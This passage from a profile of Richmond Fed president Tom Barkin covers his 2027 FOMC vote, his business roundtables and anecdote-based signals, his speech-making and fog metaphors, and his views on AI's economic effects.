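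Barkin takes over the group's vote from Paulson at the first scheduled meeting of 2027. That year will almost certainly be his last as a voter, because the Fed's tenure limit requires him to leave before Richmond's next turn in 2030.

One vote would not have changed the result in October, and it will not change most decisions in 2027. It would matter more if the committee split over how quickly to raise rates, which Barkin says is still an open question. Investors already expect at least one increase in 2027. Barkin has never voted to raise rates when inflation was well above target, since it was close to 2 percent when he voted for the 2018 increases. If the majority wants to raise rates faster than he does, or to stop sooner, he will have to decide whether to dissent for the first time.

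## How he gathers information and speaks in public: speeches and interviews

Barkin told the Richmond directors that he knows how businesses make decisions, and his argument has changed little since. According to Hendrick's *Head of Richmond Fed Shares Economic Outlook*, in October 2019 he pointed to his experience of hiring, firing and changing prices. Any economist can see from the figures that prices are rising, but Barkin thinks somebody who knows how companies work is better placed to find out why, and what managers will do next.

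In theory, inflation tends to stay low as long as businesses and households expect it to. Barkin told Bloomberg Radio in June 2025 that he believes this because he saw it in business, where a supplier needed a very good reason to ask a retailer for 8 percent more when inflation was 2 percent. He has much less faith in measures of expectations, because bond prices also move for other reasons and survey answers depend on the wording of the questions. His rule of thumb is that a business weighs today's inflation against its trust that the Fed will get back to 2 percent. On that view, inflation comes down over several years, as it did after the early 1980s.

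Barkin's experience at McKinsey can also mislead him. He spent most of his years there in what he now regards as an unusually calm period, when suppliers had little power to raise prices. In 2021 he underestimated inflation, even though pricing is the subject he knows best.

### On the road in the Fifth District

Barkin plans his visits around the FOMC's meetings, which are about six weeks apart. In April 2025, at the Council on Foreign Relations' *C. Peter McColough Series on International Economics With Tom Barkin*, he said he leaves each meeting with a few questions and works out which companies can answer them. That spring the main question was tariffs. He and his staff talked to several groups of farmers in eastern North Carolina and Virginia, and to a clothing manufacturer in Mexico. They also held roundtables with government contractors about federal cuts. Before the next FOMC meeting,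 the Richmond team holds one session on the data and another on what its contacts have said. Barkin estimated that he personally hears from about 150 businesses between meetings, including those at roundtables.

The bank's totals are larger because they include his staff. In the bank's magazine, Holland (2025, *How Anecdotes Inform the Fed*) counts more than 3,600 interactions in 2024, almost half of them in rural areas. Barkin had by then visited counties with over 85 percent of the district's population. For 2025 the Richmond Fed reports nearly 4,000 "touch points." About one in ten of these, just over 400, were sit-down conversations, held with more than 300 firms.

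Barkin makes a point of visiting small towns. In Marion, Virginia, in 2025, he spent an hour and a half walking Main Street and asking every small business about demand, tariffs and prices. He said restaurants and factories in small towns still could not find workers when the national labor figures looked balanced. Some of what he learns has little to do with interest rates. Driving through the towns outside Raleigh, he saw one development after another of houses at around $300,000 on former farmland, while builders put up far less around Washington. He concluded that what matters most is the supply of land and how fast a town lets people build on it, neither of which the FOMC can change.

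He also uses his public talks to collect information. He speaks mostly to chambers of commerce, business groups and colleges, and he often ends by asking the audience about their hiring and prices or inviting them to join the bank's surveys. The Richmond Fed's *Tom Barkin Speaking on August 13 in Greenville, S.C* (2026), a notice published a week ahead, describes the usual arrangements. The bank posts the text online as he starts to speak, the audience asks questions, and reporters get a separate session afterwards. He also writes essays, and did so especially during the pandemic. The Richmond Fed lists about 20 speeches and essays for 2021, compared with ten for 2025. Some cover subjects far from monetary policy, such as remote work and the disappearance of flu.

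Regional Fed presidents have brought local reports to the FOMC since the 1930s, and since the early 1980s the Reserve Banks have published theirs before each meeting in a summary called the Beige Book. Barkin continues this practice but says he asks better questions. He mainly asks people who own or run businesses or other organizations, so much of what he reports about shoppers comes from the firms that sell to them. He checks it against weekly card-spending figures.

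### Anecdotes and data

Barkin says statistics are better evidence than conversations, because the samples are bigger and statisticians collect the data properly. But the data arrive about six weeks late, and the agencies then revise them three times. He uses conversations to spot turns in the economy before they appear in the data and to explain figures that look odd, but he does not let one company's story override the statistics.

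At The Economic Club of Washington, D.C.'s *Executive Conversation* (2025), Barkin conceded that economists give little weight to what "my buddy Billy" said over dinner, so he has hundreds of these conversations and backs them up with surveys. Around 2023, the Richmond Fed began asking firms whether they were raising prices faster, more slowly or at the same pace as before the pandemic. In the second half of that year, when many people were declaring victory over inflation, two-thirds of firms still said they were raising prices faster. Barkin argued that it was too early to celebrate, and the share did not fall until mid-2024. This is his best example because the bank put the same question to many firms, firms could have answered either way, and inflation has still not returned to 2 percent.

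*Richmond Fed's Tom Barkin* (Ruderman, 2026) gives an example of the other use, explanation. Poultry processors on Maryland's Eastern Shore lost Haitian workers when the government revoked the workers' temporary protected status, which had let them live and work in the United States. The plants replaced them without major disruption. Barkin took that as a sign that more people were available for work than he might otherwise have thought.

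### The crowded mall in Bristol

His most frequent example is Bristol, a town on the border between Virginia and Tennessee. He says that on May 1, 2020, Tennessee had lifted its pandemic restrictions and Virginia had not, and the malls on the Tennessee side were packed. He describes this as his first sign that people would spend heavily once they could, which they did. WilmingtonBiz (2021) reported that by May 2021 he was telling the Wilmington chamber that spending had come back faster than employment. He also cited a full airport parking lot as evidence that travel was returning.

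The crowd at the mall is the only detail common to every version of the story, and the versions differ on how Barkin learned about it. In April 2025 he said he had been in Bristol. In June he said a real estate developer in western Virginia had told him about the mall. In November, in *Operating with Limited Data*, Barkin (2025) credited businesses in Bristol. In August 2026, by Ruderman's account, he had gone there and found the mall full himself. He may have done all of these things.

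During the 2020 reopening, Barkin told Schneider of Reuters that mall owners had seen traffic "like Black Friday." He heard about the packed malls early but did not base a forecast on them. "I don't think you can say anything with any conclusiveness at this point," he said, adding that it could be months before anyone knew.

That reading was right, because a mall will probably be full just after a lockdown whether or not a lasting boom follows. People have weeks of shopping to catch up on, and Virginians whose nearby stores were closed could drive across town. The crowd showed that many people were not too afraid to shop, but how long they would keep spending depended on vaccines and stimulus payments that were still to come.

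A remembered success also doesn't show how often such signals mislead. To judge that, one would need a list of the signals he noted at the time, including those that came to nothing. His speeches supply a few. In the November 2025 speech, shortly after the Bristol story, he said his outreach led him to believe that inflation "isn't likely to increase much." It was then a little under 3 percent on the Fed's preferred measure, and by June 2026 it was 3.7 percent. Much of the rise came from an oil shock that Virginia business owners could not have foreseen. But core inflation, which leaves out food and energy, had also risen, to 3.3 percent.

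Something similar happened with tariffs. In a February 2026 speech on the Richmond Fed website, he said many firms that had been determined to pass on tariffs now admitted that customers would not pay, and he called this good news for inflation. By November, firms told him they were trying to pass on costs they had absorbed until then. He may have accurately reported what firms thought in January, but their views then were a poor guide to what they would do by the fall.

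The accuracy of a third signal is harder to judge. Barkin said in November 2025 that employers described the labor market as "balanced" but seemed to have plenty of good applicants, so it was probably weaker than the data suggested. Bloomberg's *Richmond Fed’s Barkin Sees Cause for Caution on Labor Market* (2025) led with the remark. Unemployment has since fallen, to 4.1 percent in July 2026, but that month's report also showed a loss of 23,000 jobs. Barkin attributes this to fewer people looking for work.

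Some evidence supports the general method. Holland cites research by Charles Gascon and Joseph Martorana of the St. Louis Fed, who found that the Beige Book has provided statistically useful real-time information about the business cycle for more than 50 years. She also describes how William Poole, then president of the St. Louis Fed, came to support a rate cut in October 2007 because his contacts sounded gloomier than the data, months before the recession appeared in official figures. But the Beige Book combines reports from twelve Reserve Banks, so its record doesn't show how well any one president interprets what contacts say.

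### How he builds a speech

Barkin likes analogies and usually uses one throughout a speech. The best known dates from March 2025, when businesses did not know what tariffs they would face. He compared them to drivers in dense fog, who are afraid to speed up because they cannot see ahead and afraid to brake because somebody may be behind them, so they pull over and put on their hazard lights. He meant that businesses were neither investing nor laying people off. He repeated the analogy at the Council on Foreign Relations and the Economic Club of Washington. Business North Carolina's *Businesses operating in a foggy zone, Barkin says* reports that he also used it on a trip that included a visit to the Lumberton Rotary Club.

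Barkin returned to the fog metaphor in later speeches. In August 2025 he said the fog was lifting. When a government shutdown then cut off official data, he compared his position to bringing a boat ashore with the lighthouse dark. He said the fog was lifting again in February 2026, but in a March speech, *Driving Through Economic Fog (Still)*, Barkin (2026) said it had "deepened and spread." In May he asked whether the economy was sailing into calmer seas, according to the Richmond Fed's *Speeches* page.

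Barkin's examples from business explain more than his weather metaphors do. In the February speech he described a boardroom where the sales team wants to hold prices down to protect volume and the finance team wants to raise them to protect margins. When inflation is high, the finance team can cite it to win the argument. The example puts his theory of expectations in terms familiar to anyone who has sat through a budget meeting. He built his November 2026 speech, *The Rooms Driving the Economy*, around similar decisions by households and firms.

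In August, Barkin (2026) organized *The Mysterious U.S. Economy* around four mysteries instead, each a fact that did not seem to fit. One was hard to reconcile with his earlier image of businesses as drivers parked in fog. Business investment grew at an annual rate of 9.5 percent in the first half of 2026, compared with an average of 5.8 percent in the decade before the pandemic, even though tariffs were still unsettled and there was a war in the Middle East. Barkin said that many business leaders had decided uncertainty was now normal and they could not wait any longer. That is plausible, but the fog image gave listeners no reason to expect it.

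On the fourth mystery, whether inflation would come down without further rate increases, he presented both sides and did not say which he thought more likely. He added that even if inflation had become embedded, weaker demand, rather than the Fed, might bring it down. The FOMC's next move was a fifth mystery, and he declined to "spoil the plot." He had been just as open about withholding guidance in November 2025, when he told his audience that the lack of it was "intentional."

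Barkin has a reasonable case for avoiding public rate forecasts. He dislikes the dot plot, the chart of FOMC participants' unnamed rate forecasts, because each dot depends on a guess about the economy and reporters treat it as a promise. His contacts have changed their minds so quickly that he would often have had to take a forecast back. But he could say what would change his vote without promising anything. In 2021 he gave a speech on the merits of guidance tied to economic outcomes instead of dates. In August 2026 he offered neither kind, and named no level of inflation or inflation expectations at which he would want higher rates. His audience in Greenville could learn why firms raise prices, but not whether he wanted to raise interest rates. He also told Bloomberg Radio that officials speak so often because markets do some of the Fed's work when investors understand where rates are heading,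 but an evenly balanced speech does little to help investors understand that.

Audiences seem to like Barkin's speaking style. Matt Kelly of the property company JBG Smith told him at the Economic Club of Washington that he was "an economist who talks like a normal person." The event was a friendly one, and one of the Richmond Fed's own directors was asking the questions.

### What he says about artificial intelligence

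Barkin's view of artificial intelligence (AI) and productivity has barely changed. In April 2025 he suspected that AI had contributed "not much so far" to the recent rise in output per worker. He credited the labor shortage after the pandemic, which forced firms to automate and rethink their staffing, and in August 2026 he still attributed the vast majority of the gains to that shortage. He expects AI to contribute more when many firms come under pressure at once, which he says is how computers finally raised productivity in the early 1990s and online commerce did after 2001.

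He has become a little more cautious about jobs. On his Lumberton trip in the spring of 2025, he said he was not worried about there being enough jobs, only about finding enough child care and health workers. By August 2026 he was reporting that firms were holding off on hiring, partly to test whether AI would let them manage without new hires. He still saw no clear path to a smaller workforce from most uses of AI, except among computer programmers and customer service representatives.

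AI's role in his account of demand has grown the most. In November 2025 he credited it with strong business investment but joked that he had got through most of his speech without mentioning "the two omnipresent letters." Three months later he warned that demand rested largely on the AI industry and on wealthy customers, and that a slump in the industry could hurt those customers through the stock market. In August 2026 he said that in one week earlier that year, companies had announced nearly $700 billion of expected AI investment.

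Barkin thinks AI could push prices up or down. Higher productivity would lower costs, while a continuing investment boom or firms using AI to raise their prices would add to inflation. He also said AI investment seemed "impervious" to interest rates. If so, a rate increase would have to work by slowing other spending.
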